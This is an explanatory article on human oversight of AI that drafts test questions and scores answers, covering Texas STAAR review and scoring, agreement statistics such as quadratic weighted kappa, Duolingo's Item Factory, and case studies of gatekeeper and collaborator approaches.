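# Human oversight of AI in writing test questions and scoring answers

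## How tests are written and scored, and where people come in

Human oversight of AI in testing means people directing, checking and correcting software that drafts test questions or scores answers. State education departments, testing companies, universities and individual teachers now use such software for anything from classroom quizzes to professional licensing exams. Nearly all of them say that people remain in charge, but they can mean very different things by this. In one programme, an expert approves every question before a test taker sees it. In another, software scores most of the essays and people look at a portion of them.

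Testing organisations developed most of the human checks before they used AI, to catch mistakes by human question writers and scorers. Texas is a useful example of the ordinary process because the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest 2023–2024* describes the procedure for STAAR, the state's school tests, in some detail. STAAR results affect who may graduate from high school, which pupils must get extra teaching, and schools' official ratings.

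### What a test is supposed to measure

Every test samples a small part of what a person can do, and someone draws a conclusion from that sample. Test developers call the knowledge or skill they want to measure the *construct*. For a grade 5 mathematics test in Texas, the construct is roughly the mathematics that the state curriculum prescribes for that grade. A test can easily measure something else by accident. For example, a mathematics problem written in long, complicated sentences also tests reading.

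*Validity* is how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score. This definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly. Shepard (2016) describes it as a consensus that took about a century of disagreement to reach, and stresses that it ties the interpretation of a score to its use. A test might show quite well which pupils need help with fractions and still be poor evidence of how good their school is. So someone has to ask what the scores are for before calling a question or a piece of scoring software valid, and that judgment holds only for that use.

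### One question, from test plan to live use

A multiple-choice question, or *item*, on that grade 5 test might be "What is 1/2 + 1/3?" The answer is 5/6. One of the wrong options, which test writers call *distractors*, is 2/5. A pupil gets this by adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately.

Committees of Texas educators group the curriculum into reporting categories, and a blueprint then sets how many questions each category gets. Pearson, the company that develops most of the questions, works from an inventory of how many it must supply for each point of the curriculum. It picks writers for their subject knowledge or teaching experience and trains them before they begin.

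The draft then goes to Pearson's *subject-matter experts*, people who know the tested field and write or review items. They check that the content is accurate, the marked answer is right and the distractors are plausible. Specialists at the Texas Education Agency then make much the same checks. Next, the agency selects a committee of classroom teachers and curriculum specialists to represent the state's regions, types of school district and major ethnic groups. Committee members ask whether there is only one correct answer, whether each distractor has a rationale, and whether pupils will have had a chance to learn the material. They can recommend the item as it stands, ask for changes, move it to another part of the curriculum or reject it.

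The same committee does the fairness review. Its guidelines rule out stereotypes, needless mention of upsetting topics, and anything that would help or hinder a group of pupils because of who they are. If the writer set the fractions question in a story about handicaps in yacht racing, a reviewer should object, because children who sail would have an advantage unrelated to their skill with fractions.

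Reviewers can misjudge how children will respond to a question, so the next step is to try it on children in a *field test*. Texas places new items inside the live spring tests, typically six to a form in grades 3 to 8, and does not count the answers towards anyone's score. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026), a guide for state education departments, field tests can expose flaws that expert reviewers missed, such as a second plausible answer to a multiple-choice item or a scoring guide that fails to separate neighbouring levels of performance.

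The field test yields several statistics for each item. The simplest is *difficulty*, the proportion of pupils who answer correctly. Testers call this the p-value, though it is unrelated to the p-value in significance tests. An item at 0.90 is easy and one at 0.30 is hard. The p-value depends on which pupils took the item, so the agency also estimates difficulty with the Rasch model, which puts items from different years on one scale.

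*Discrimination* is how well an item separates stronger from weaker pupils. The usual measure is the point-biserial correlation between success on the item and score on the whole test. If the pupils who do best overall keep choosing 2/5 over 5/6, the correlation will be low or negative, and the most likely explanation is that someone marked the wrong answer as correct. The Texas Education Agency treats values below 0.20 as potentially too weak, and notes that an item nearly everyone gets right, or nearly everyone gets wrong, will tend to have a low value anyway.

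The last check is for *differential item functioning*, which means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. A raw gap between boys and girls would not show this, since one group might know more mathematics. Statisticians therefore sort pupils into bands of similar proficiency and compare the groups within each band. Suppose that in one band 60 of 100 boys and 50 of 100 girls answer correctly. The boys' odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the girls' are 50 to 50, or 1, so the ratio is 1.5. Combining the ratios from all the bands gives the Mantel-Haenszel alpha, where 1 means that equally proficient boys and girls do equally well. The agency then grades the item A, B or C, for negligible, moderate or large differences.

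An item can get a bad grade without being biased, because the gap between groups could come from something the test is meant to measure and one group has practiced less. Texas has content specialists review the flagged items and decide whether to keep them. Accepted items go into a bank, from which the agency and its contractors assemble tests to match the blueprint. For the high school tests, a panel of university experts reads the content once more.

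Lorié and Dadey cite estimates that creating and reviewing one item for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of samples of American pupils, costs $3,700 on average, with a range from $1,000 to more than $20,000. A cheaper way to produce usable drafts would have a ready market, but it would not by itself reduce the cost of review and field testing.

### One essay, from rubric to final score

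Essays are scored with a *rubric*, a written description of what earns each score, instead of an answer key. In Texas the rubric gives 0 to 3 points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to 2 for spelling, grammar and other conventions. Each essay is scored twice, and the two scores are added to give a total out of 10.

Words like "development" are vague until people agree on examples. Before live scoring begins, staff from the Texas Education Agency and Pearson meet with Texas educators to agree on scores for essays from the field test. Testers often call this range-finding. Some of the essays become the anchor set, which shows scorers what a typical essay at each score looks like. Others go into practice sets, which include borderline cases, and into a qualifying test.

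Human scorers in Texas need a four-year college degree and must pass the qualifying test within two attempts. As they work, supervisors give them some essays that already have a settled score, without identifying which ones, and count how often the scorers' judgements match. A scorer who keeps disagreeing with the settled scores leaves the project, and other people rescore that scorer's essays. The rules are this strict because poorly trained raters may apply the criteria in idiosyncratic ways and so bring error into the scores, as Wolfe (2020) explains in *Human Scoring with Automated Scoring in Mind*.

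Since the 2023–2024 school year, most of these essays have gone first to a *scoring engine*, software that assigns scores to written or spoken answers. The engine scores each essay twice, using slightly different versions of its program. If the two scores are the same or one point apart, their sum becomes the *score of record*, the one that is reported. If they differ by more than one point, the essay goes to a human supervisor or scoring director, and that person's score is doubled to give the score of record. Sending selected answers to a person is called *routing*. The engine handles blank and indecipherable answers by itself, but people must confirm its decision when it marks any other answer as impossible to score.

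Human scorers also score a quarter of the answers, and the agency compares their scores with the engine's throughout the scoring period. This resembles a *read-behind*, in which people score a sample of answers a second time to check quality. School districts can ask for a rescore, and the state waives the fee if the score goes up.

Two matching engine scores are probably weaker evidence than two matching human scores, because two versions of one program are likely to share faults, while two people can misread an essay in different ways. This is one reason the quarter scored by people matters. It is also one reason the agency and its scoring contractor, Cambium Assessment, compared the engine's scores with human scores from spring 2023 before switching to the engine. They found the two comparable.

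This kind of consistency is part of *reliability*, which Livingston (2018) defines in *Test Reliability* as the extent to which scores stay the same across different occasions, editions of a test or raters. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, a wrong answer key penalises the same correct answer every time, so scores can be highly consistent and still misleading. Lorié and Dadey note that state programmes set their scoring engines so that identical answers always get identical scores. That removes one source of inconsistency, but an engine that underrates a certain kind of essay will still do so for every pupil who writes one.

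### How closely two scorers agree

When a state or a company claims that its engine scores as well as a person, the evidence is usually a measure of agreement. *Exact agreement* is the share of answers to which both scorers give the same score. Suppose a person and an engine each score 100 short answers from 0 to 2:

| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: 0** | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
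| **Human: 1** | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| **Human: 2** | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| **Total** | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

They match on 20 + 40 + 20 answers, so exact agreement is 80%. The figure makes no allowance for luck, and it treats a miss by one point like a miss by two. *Quadratic weighted kappa* corrects for both. It is 1 minus the ratio of weighted observed disagreement to weighted expected disagreement:

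kappa = 1 − (sum of w × observed) / (sum of w × expected), with w = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

The two scores are i and j, and k is the number of possible scores, here 3. A match therefore has weight 0, a one-point gap has weight 1/4, and a two-point gap has weight 1. Twenty answers in the table are one point apart and none are two points apart, so the weighted observed disagreement is 20 × 1/4 = 5.

The expected disagreement is the amount that would appear if the two sets of scores had the same totals but were unrelated. Each cell would then hold its row total times its column total, divided by 100. For example, the cell for a human score of 0 and a machine score of 1 would hold 25 × 50 / 100 = 12.5 answers. The four cells with a one-point gap would hold 50 answers in all and contribute 12.5 at a weight of 1/4. The two cells with a two-point gap would hold 6.25 answers each and contribute another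 12.5 at full weight. The expected disagreement is therefore 25, and kappa is 1 − 5/25 = 0.80.

Exact agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.80 here by coincidence. If the totals and the 80 matches stayed the same but all twenty disagreements were two points wide, exact agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would drop to 0.20.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the convention of calling 0.60 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and 0.80 or above "almost perfect". Two human scorers typically reach about 0.7 to 0.8 on the essay tasks that researchers use for comparison, according to Lorié and Dadey.

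Kappa was the most common measure in the studies behind *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, but it has well-known faults. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, show that it can be unstable or misleading depending on the number of answers, the range of scores and how unevenly the scores are spread. Changing the table's rows to 5, 5, 0; 5, 70, 5; and 0, 5, 5 illustrates the last problem. There are still 80 matches and twenty one-point misses, but kappa falls to 0.50. Most answers are now in the middle, so chance alone would produce less disagreement, and the same twenty misses lower kappa more. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the scores are spread.

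### From templates to language models

Software could write test items long before chatbots. In the older form of *automatic item generation*, an expert builds a template and a program fills it in. The fractions item could become "What is 1/a + 1/b?", with rules for choosing a and b and for working out the correct answer and the distractors. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024) say in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* that the method has produced many good items, but that it still relies heavily on experts and the items look alike. Lorié and Dadey cite guidance that the method becomes worthwhile at about 250 items.

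Language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text, made templates unnecessary. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Test Construction* (Suárez-Álvarez, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt from 2018, in which a researcher trained a neural network on 3,000 items from a pool of personality questions. By 2020 another team was generating questions with OpenAI's GPT-2 and using a second model, BERT, to filter out the incoherent and unanswerable ones. Today a developer can describe the wanted item in ordinary language and get much more varied results than a template produces. But approving a written request doesn't assure an expert that every resulting item will have a sound structure, as approving a template largely does. Bulut and colleagues also found that many studies of generated items skipped the trial on test takers.

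Scoring engines changed in a similar way, but less abruptly. The older engines measured linguistic features of an essay, and developers kept the features that best predicted the scores human experts gave. State testing programmes have used automated scoring for at least two decades, and by 2013 well-built engines agreed with human scorers about as well as two humans agreed with each other. In 2020 Cambium added language models configured to sort answers into score categories rather than write text. Lorié and Dadey report that a 2024 study adapted open models to scoring and reached a kappa of around 0.78 on eight essay tasks. A 2025 study reached 0.83 on the same essays by combining language models with the older linguistic features.

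Engines of both kinds learn from answers that people have already scored. A newer approach gives a general-purpose model the rubric and sample essays, as a trainer would give a new scorer, and asks it for a score. In 2024 researchers found that GPT-4's performance varied too much across tasks for this use, but that model is now several generations old. The work has since spread beyond typed essays. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) covers models that grade handwritten examinations criterion by criterion, and its main measure is still quadratic weighted kappa. Lorié and Dadey insist that even when a model needs no training on scored answers, a programme must have answers from real test takers to check the model's accuracy.

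### Three views of the human role

On the *gatekeeper* view, a person must approve each AI output before anyone uses it. On the *collaborator* view, people and AI should shape the question or score together as they produce it. On the *supervisor* view, people should set the rules for an automated system, check samples of its output and handle the exceptions.

Authors use these descriptive labels loosely, as they do the catch-all phrase "human in the loop". Lorié and Dadey apply that phrase both to item writers who accept or reject an AI's suggestions one at a time and to automated scoring, where experts choose and score the training essays and the engine does the rest. Bulut and colleagues introduce it as a collaborative approach to item generation and, in the same paragraph, call for people to monitor and supervise the system.

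Lorié and Dadey also ask how far the person depends on the machine, which is a more useful question. An experienced item writer can tell a good draft from a bad one and can work without the software. A teacher who receives automated advice on what to teach next, but can't see how the system produced it, is in a much weaker position.

Real programmes mix the three. In Texas, people must approve every item before it appears on a live test, which is gatekeeping, although human writers draft the items. A scoring engine scores English essays first, and people work mostly as supervisors. Only people score essays on the Spanish version of the same tests.

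## The gatekeeper view, that a person must approve everything before it counts

The committees that review test items in Texas judge each draft without needing to know how the writer arrived at it. Supporters of the gatekeeper view think the same arrangement works when a language model writes the draft, because AI output is a draft like any other and affects nobody until a qualified person accepts it.

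Steighner (2026), in *Is AI the answer?*, argues for the gatekeeper view from her own work in high-stakes testing. She points out that drafts by human experts rarely reach an exam without a lot of editing, and that the first version often "looks nothing like the item that makes it onto the exam". She wants AI drafts to go through the same process. She thinks testers should then call the item "AI-infused" rather than "AI-generated", because people with the right expertise have made sure that it is accurate and fair.

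Steighner works for Surpass, which sells item-writing software with an AI assistant and stands to gain from a gentler name. Her main point still seems right. A wrong answer key does the same harm, and a good item is just as good, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The new label is harder to defend, since it would cover both an item that an expert spent an hour rebuilding and one that an expert passed in thirty seconds. She also reports that in a Surpass case study, items drafted with AI needed fewer edits than items drafted without it. The AI drafts may have been better, or the reviewers may have been less critical of them, and a count of edits can't show which. A record of what reviewers did to each item would be more useful than a label. Song and Weber ask for a record of feedback, approvals and edits in *Human-in-the-loop AI*, their checklist for medical educators.

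Another argument for the view is that the stakes are high. Universities use the Duolingo English Test (DET) mainly for admissions decisions, and Burstein (2025) argues in *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* that "human oversight is essential" because such results can change a person's education. If an applicant complains about a question, someone who read it and judged it fair can explain why. Steighner notes that some accreditation bodies also require human involvement. Duolingo adds that expert review is "a crucial step in any test-development process", whether a machine or a person wrote the items.

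### Inside Duolingo's Item Factory

Duolingo calls its version of this process the Item Factory. The DET is an online test that takes about an hour, and software picks many of its questions based on how the test taker did on earlier ones. People take it all year round, so the company needs a very large stock of items. If the stock were small, test takers could memorise the questions and pass them on.

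Experts first design a type of task. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* (Runge, Attali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company produced a listening task in which the test taker plays a student talking to a professor or a classmate. Experts chose 130 short scenarios. The language model GPT-3 expanded these into almost 18,000 detailed ones and then wrote nearly 125,000 conversations. Each line that the student speaks became a multiple-choice item, with the original line as the correct answer. Software took the wrong options from other conversations and left out any that fitted too well.

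Automated screening then removes drafts with obvious defects. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that include length, grammar and spelling. The test's technical manual (Duolingo, 2025) adds filters for biased language and for words that would be unacceptable in any context. In *The interactive reading task*, Attali, Runge and colleagues (2022) also discarded passages that were repetitive or contained a sentence to which the language model gave a very low probability. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026), a design for tests built around AI, also includes mechanical screening but cautions that "an item can pass every structural check and still be a bad item".

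People see the remaining drafts during the item quality review. In the pilot of the listening task, ten reviewers checked that each conversation made sense, that the marked answer was right and that the distractors were wrong. They picked the best four of up to six distractors, rewrote whatever needed it, and abandoned any task that would take more than 20 minutes to fix. Four expert reviewers then checked the edits.

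Three people then reviewed each task for fairness and bias and passed or failed it. They looked for anything controversial, too specific to one culture or unfamiliar to test takers around the world. The 2025 manual describes much the same sequence, with fact-checking during the quality review and two or three people on the fairness review.

Two pilots have published figures:

| | Reading pilot (2022) | Listening pilot (2024) |
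|---|---|---|
| Generated by GPT-3 | over 14,000 passages | nearly 125,000 conversations |
| Sent to human reviewers | 789 | 900 |
| Passed item quality review | no separate figure | 725 |
| Passed fairness and bias review | no separate figure | 719 |
| Kept at the end | 454 (58%) | 713 (79%) |
| Total review time for each | about 15 minutes | about 1 hour |

The reading pilot used 12 outside reviewers and six Duolingo employees, and the listening pilot used 25 outside reviewers and six employees. The outside reviewers all had at least a bachelor's degree in linguistics, language studies or a related field, and experience teaching and assessing language.

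In the listening pilot, the quality reviewers rejected 175 tasks and the fairness reviewers rejected only six. The second figure understates how common fairness problems were, because the quality reviewers had already edited out the clear ones.

The rejection rates also don't show how many drafts were faulty. The reading reviewers discarded anything that needed more than a few minor edits, while the listening reviewers were willing to spend 20 minutes on repairs. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 58% and 79%. Reviewers left about 47% of the roughly 14,700 distractors in the final listening tasks exactly as the software chose them. They edited nearly all of the rest and wrote 202 themselves.

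GPT-3 is many generations old, and current models probably make fewer of the mistakes that these reviewers corrected. Von Davier and colleagues say Duolingo still counts how many items pass untouched, how many pass after editing and how many fail, but they give no rejection rates for newer models.

### When the output is a score

When the gatekeeper view is applied to scoring, software suggests a mark for a pupil's answer, perhaps with a reason for each criterion in the rubric. The mark counts only after the teacher has also read the answer and confirmed or changed the mark. A teacher who reads the software's reasons but not the answer is only checking whether the reasons sound sensible, which is a different and much easier job.

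Duolingo doesn't apply this rule to its own test. Software scores the speaking and writing tasks, and the company relies on evidence that the software agrees with trained human raters. For writing, the manual reports a correlation of 0.85 between automated and human scores, compared with 0.87 between two human raters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores always rise and fall together in exact proportion.

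Reviewing time is one likely reason for treating items and scores differently. In the listening pilot, each conversation appeared in an average of 464 test sessions, so an hour of review comes to about eight seconds per use. A mark applies to only one person, so the time spent checking it can't be spread in this way. Test takers completed 467,174 certified DET tests between July 2024 and June 2025. If confirming the score for one piece of writing from each test took five minutes, the total would be almost 39,000 hours. A teacher with 30 essays would need two and a half hours. Requiring a person to approve every score is therefore much easier in a classroom than in a large testing programme.

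### What a gatekeeper has to assume

A reviewer can stop a bad item only if the fault is visible in the finished text. Wrong keys and clumsy distractors are usually visible, at least to someone who knows the subject, but some kinds of bias are not. Church, Belzak and colleagues, whose study Duolingo (2025) summarises, compared reviewers' judgements with test data and found that bias between genders was easier to detect than bias between nationalities. One writing prompt about academic preferences favoured Chinese test takers, and Church said that the team would not have flagged it. More cases like this would be strong evidence against the assumption that reviewers can see an item's faults, especially if experts reread the item alongside the statistics and still couldn't find the fault.

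Other faults show up only across a set of items. Runge and colleagues found that 25 academic subjects made up over 90% of the scenarios that named a subject in GPT-3's first batch. A reviewer could have read every scenario, found nothing wrong, and approved a test with far too narrow a range of subjects. The team noticed the problem only because it counted subjects across the batch, and it then had GPT-3 rewrite scenarios around neglected subjects.

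The view also depends on reviewers judging independently of the AI. An expert who answers a question before looking at the key can compare the two answers, but one who first sees the key with a fluent explanation may check only whether the explanation is convincing. Song and Weber suggest prompting the model to justify the correct answer and explain why each distractor is wrong. This may well help the reviewer, as intended, but it also means that the reviewer reads the model's reasoning first.

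A fair test would be to give two groups of reviewers the same drafts, some with wrong answer keys, and show the model's explanations to only one group. If that group approved more of the wrong keys, its judgement was not independent. Researchers have done something similar for scoring in several experiments, by showing teachers a deliberately wrong mark.

Reviewers also need enough time, knowledge and authority to reject items. Duolingo trains its reviewers, tests them by mixing items with known verdicts into their work, and may retrain anyone who passes everything. But it also tracks how many items each reviewer completes, and von Davier and colleagues note that a drop in reviewer efficiency may slow the supply of new items. Managers could easily mistake a reviewer's care for inefficiency. Signs that reviewers lack time or authority would include acceptance rates that rise as deadlines approach,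 or managers who overrule rejections.

Even well-qualified reviewers with plenty of time may apply different standards. The ten reviewers in the listening pilot each changed between 25% and 48% of the content they saw, and those who edited more tended to end up with easier items. Some of the difference may come from the tasks they happened to get, but the standard for approval probably still varied somewhat between reviewers.

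Finally, gatekeepers assume that the errors they miss are rare, or that later statistics will catch them. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, studied 52,759 English and mathematics items written for state tests. The testing programme permanently rejected 34% of them, 14% before a field test and about 20% later. Experts normally have to accept items before a field test, yet about 23% of the items that pupils tried were later rejected.

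Some of those later rejections had nothing to do with the item's content, and in the part of the data where Maeda and Lu examined the reasons for rejection, only 19% of rejected items had a usable reason on record. It is therefore hard to say how many rejections a better reviewer could have prevented. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that few unsuitable items get past review. More encouragingly, the later checks did stop these items.

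Statistics can't catch everything, though. A false statement in a reading passage may have no effect on who answers correctly. Statistics can also come too late. Duolingo's *What if new test items didn't need to wait?* reports that the company has added tens of thousands of vocabulary items to the DET without traditional pretesting. These items count towards scores immediately, at a reduced weight that grows as data comes in, so some people receive their results before the statistics can correct any errors. Monitoring after release can limit that harm but can't remove it. A mark that a teacher has confirmed has even less protection, because no large group of other test takers will ever produce statistics about it. Errors that came to light only through complaints, rescoring or an outside audit would be the clearest evidence against relying on later checks.

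### A worked example of the workload

Some invented numbers show how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose that a model drafts 1,000 items and 20% of them have a fault that should keep them off the test. Reviewers catch 80% of the faulty items and never reject a sound one. They reject 160 of the 200 faulty items and accept the other 40, along with all 800 sound ones. The share of faulty items among those accepted is

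f(1 − c) / (1 − fc) = 0.04 / 0.84, or about 4.8%

where f is the share of drafts that are faulty and c is the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch. A test of 50 items drawn at random from the accepted ones would contain two or three faulty items on average. Only about one such test in twelve would contain none.

A second reviewer who also catches 80%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would cut the 40 to 8. But if both reviewers miss the same faults, perhaps because neither knows the culture in which a phrase would cause offence, all 40 remain. This is a good reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds, as Duolingo does for its fairness review, rather than add more people who think alike.

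At the speeds of Duolingo's two pilots, reviewing the 1,000 drafts would take between 250 and 1,000 hours. The model could produce 10,000 drafts almost as easily, but the same staff could then give each draft only a tenth of the attention. If reviewers then caught only half of the 2,000 faulty items, the 9,000 items they accepted would include 1,000 faulty ones, or 11%. Steighner had a similar worry when automatic item generation first became fashionable. She wanted AI to help assemble tests instead, because many new items would only create a backlog for the same experts.

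Better drafts would help a good deal. If only 5% of drafts were faulty and reviewers still caught 80% of those, about 1% of the accepted items would be faulty. But reviewers who rarely see a bad draft might read less closely, and if they caught only 50%, 2.6% of the accepted items would be faulty.

Software could also screen out some drafts before people review them. Maeda and Lu trained a model to predict which items the testing programme had rejected. At a strict setting, it flagged 91% of the rejected mathematics items but let through only 56% of the acceptable ones. If it did equally well on the 1,000 invented drafts, reviewers would have 466 left to read, of which 18 would be faulty. If they caught 80% of those, about 4 faulty items would remain among some 450 accepted. The software would also discard 352 sound drafts, which matters little when new ones are easy to produce. This estimate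 is probably optimistic, because faults that are hard for software to find may be hard for people too. The model was also poor at identifying items with bias or accessibility problems, especially in English.

A gatekeeper could accept this kind of screening, since a person still approves every item that passes. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) goes further, proposing that software reject or regenerate the worst items and send only the doubtful ones to an expert, for example those with a confidence score between 0.60 and 0.89. That would save much more time, but if the software gave a bad item a high confidence score, no reviewer would see it before the test.

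## The collaborator view, that people and AI should write and judge together

By the time a gatekeeper sees a question, it already has a topic, a scenario, facts and a mistake behind each wrong answer. Supporters of the collaborator view want experts to be involved earlier, choosing the sources, writing the instructions and responding to each draft while it is still easy to change, much as an editor works with a writer from the outline onwards.

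The best argument for collaboration is that experts have information that the model lacks and that a reader of the finished text may not think to check. A teacher, for example, knows what the class has learned so far and which data the students will have to open. If the teacher provides this information at the start, the model produces fewer bad drafts.

### An instructor and two dozen versions of an exam

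A spring 2025 project at Franklin University Switzerland illustrates the argument well. *AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation* (Burke, 2025) describes how an instructor there used ChatGPT (the o4-mini-high model) to write take-home exams for two business courses. Students could easily share answers at home, so the instructor wanted about two dozen versions of equal difficulty.

The instructor first sorted the features of each question into what test developers call *radicals*, which change the difficulty when they are changed, and *incidentals*, which don't. In a question about how much a share price fluctuates, the method of calculation is a radical and the company's name is an incidental. The prompts also listed what students couldn't yet do.

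The instructor then read the drafts as they appeared and found several faults. One draft asked for the volatility of Tesla's shares "between 2020–2021", which students could interpret in several ways, so the instructor requested an exact 30-day period. Another told students to analyse Airbnb hosts with more than eight apartments in Austin, but the dataset contained almost no such hosts. A third required students to know what Black Friday is, though they came from many countries, and a fourth included an invented statistic about Tesla. The instructor wrote the corrections into a new prompt, and later drafts needed little change.

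The Austin question reads well, and a reviewer could easily have approved it without opening the data. A very careful reviewer would have caught the fault, but might then have had to fix it in version after version. Adding one instruction, that the data must contain at least 100 suitable listings, fixed the fault in every later version.

The evidence that the versions were equally hard is much weaker. Burke compared students' grades with those of the previous year's classes, whose exams the instructor had written alone, and found no significant difference in either course (p = 0.55 and p = 0.86). A high p-value doesn't show that two exams are equally hard, and the students were different people. Class averages also can't show whether one student got a harder version than another. Some students may have, because the prompt let the method of calculation vary between versions even though the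 instructor had classed it as a radical. One of the methods, beta, compares a share's movements with those of the whole market, so it needs a second set of data that a standard deviation does not.

### An expert and a template

Kıyak and Kononowicz (2025), in *Using a Hybrid of AI and Template-Based Method in Automatic Item Generation*, start the collaboration even earlier, with the template for a set of medical questions. Writing a template by hand can take an expert hours.

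In their method, the expert gives an existing question to a customised version of ChatGPT, built on GPT-4. The chatbot prompts the expert to choose which details to vary and which diagnoses those details should distinguish. In one of their two examples, the question describes a 22-year-old woman who has had a mild cough and slight body aches for a few days and has a temperature of 37°C. The expert chose to vary the cough, aches, duration and temperature, and to distinguish the common cold from seasonal influenza. The chatbot suggested three values for each detail and labelled each value as a sign of one illness or the other. After a final review, preferably with colleagues, the expert uses non-AI software to generate questions from the resulting template. The steps with the chatbot took less than ten minutes per template.

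A single label can affect several questions. If every detail in a question must point to the same diagnosis, this template produces 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8 influenza questions and 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 cold questions. One of the influenza values is a temperature between 37.5°C and 38°C. Kıyak and Kononowicz note that an expert might want to remove it to make the correct answers more evident. It would appear in four of the ten questions, so removing it would improve all four at once. A wrong value that the expert overlooked could also end up in several questions.

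In the demonstration, the expert asked for no changes, and Kıyak and Kononowicz describe the expert's new role as reviewing AI content instead of creating it. This is rather limited collaboration, since the expert made the opening choices but the model then did most of the medical reasoning. The ten minutes are evidence only of speed, because nobody assessed the quality of the resulting questions or tried them on students.

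### When nobody has all the knowledge

Collaboration may be especially useful when no single person knows everything that a test requires. An American programme that trains social workers for schools needed a test for its interns. Its social work experts had neither the time nor the training to write one, and its evaluators understood testing but not social work. *Expanding the Team* (2025) describes how they used ChatGPT-4 to help write the test.

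The two groups chose 12 learning objectives together, without AI. Two psychometricians (measurement specialists) then took six objectives each and worked with ChatGPT on one multiple-choice item per objective. Their follow-up prompts dealt mostly with form, such as telling the model to rewrite the options if the correct answer was the longest or was easy to spot because it repeated words from the question. Each item took about five minutes. A member of the programme's leadership then checked the whole set, which led to minor changes within half an hour.

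Five social work experts next reviewed the items separately and discussed them in two online meetings. They left three items unchanged and required changes to nine, or 75%. Five of the nine needed new answer options, three needed changes to both the question and the options, and the experts deleted one. In their individual reviews, the experts answered positively 93% of the time when asked whether an item matched its learning objective, but only 72% of the time when asked whether it had exactly one correct answer.

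This is roughly what one would expect given how the groups divided the work. A psychometrician can see that an option is too long, but may not see that a social worker could defend it as correct. A social worker in the drafting sessions might have caught many of these problems. The 75% therefore supports bringing subject knowledge into the collaboration more than it counts against collaborating, though 12 items are too few to conclude much either way.

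The team behind KĀʻEO, a set of tests for pupils in Hawaii who learn entirely in Hawaiian, had a similar gap. Its item writers are fluent in Hawaiian but are not statisticians, and its lead psychometrician doesn't speak the language. When the statistics showed that an item was performing badly, very few people could work out why. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann, 2025) describes a project in which AI helped explain the problems in 58 existing items of this kind.

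Google's NotebookLM, which bases its answers on documents the user supplies, analysed the items and their statistics alongside manuals, style guides and examples of good items. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turned the analysis into six plain-language briefs for item writers. The work was governed by the programme's own AI policy, which keeps the test data under community control and forbids the use of AI output that qualified people haven't checked. One reviewer checked the AI's claims against the statistics, and KĀʻEO staff judged the language and cultural content and had the final say. Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann describe people in this arrangement as the loop itself rather than a checkpoint within it.

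The staff needed that authority because the AI treated certain Hawaiian grammatical constructions as faults, although speakers regard them as valued language skills. KĀʻEO staff recognised the mistake and kept it out of the training for item writers. The AI was more useful on structure, where it identified some mathematics items that were classed as simple but required several calculations in a row, and suggested splitting them into parts. All six briefs passed review without fundamental changes, but the project has no figures yet on how often reviewers agreed with each other or whether the revised items work better.

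### A "third eye" for assessors

People can also collaborate with AI on scoring. In Australia, trainee teachers submit a portfolio of lesson plans, pupils' work and written reflections, and an assessor typically spends three to four hours on each one. *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the researchers built on GPT-4 to help assessors. The assessor forms a judgement first. The tool then offers draft feedback and an indicative score for each standard, with excerpts from the portfolio as evidence. The assessor checks these against the portfolio, changes or rejects whatever seems wrong, and decides the final score. The researchers call the tool a "third eye" because assessors can discuss where it disagreed with them when they compare their standards.

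Six assessors from one university marked one portfolio without the tool and then a different one with it:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average marking time | 79 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 90 | 45 |
| Time pressure (0 to 100) | 70 | 20 |
| Standards covered in feedback, out of 7 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Feedback that cited evidence | 33% | 78% |
| Feedback that suggested improvements | 42% | 91% |

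The two workload ratings come from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Assessors also gave the tool 87 out of 100 for usability, where anything over 68 is above average.

All six assessors marked the literacy portfolio without AI first and the mathematics portfolio with AI second, so practice or an easier portfolio could explain some of the sixfold drop in marking time, but probably not all of it. The size of the drop is also worrying. The fastest assessor took about eight minutes over a kind of portfolio that normally takes hours, which seems too little time to read it, form an independent judgement and then check the tool's evidence. The study also didn't test whether the final judgements were correct.

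Ersozlu and colleagues also compared the tool's feedback with the assessors'. The two strongly agreed in 52% of the judgements, and in another 26% they agreed overall but stressed different evidence. They reached different conclusions in 15%, and in the remaining 7% the tool cited evidence that the assessor hadn't mentioned. The last two groups matter most for the collaborator view, because a second opinion could change the result in those cases. Some of the disagreements arose because the tool had generalised from a few excerpts. Others led assessors to return to the portfolio and explain what they counted as sufficient evidence.

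### Keeping a standard while reading fluent drafts

This collaboration depends on experts remembering what a good question or a fair score looks like after reading several polished drafts. Several of the Australian assessors said they had to slow down over borderline decisions because fluent feedback could hide weak reasoning. Their edits are mildly reassuring, since the assessors often toned down confident claims based on weak evidence.

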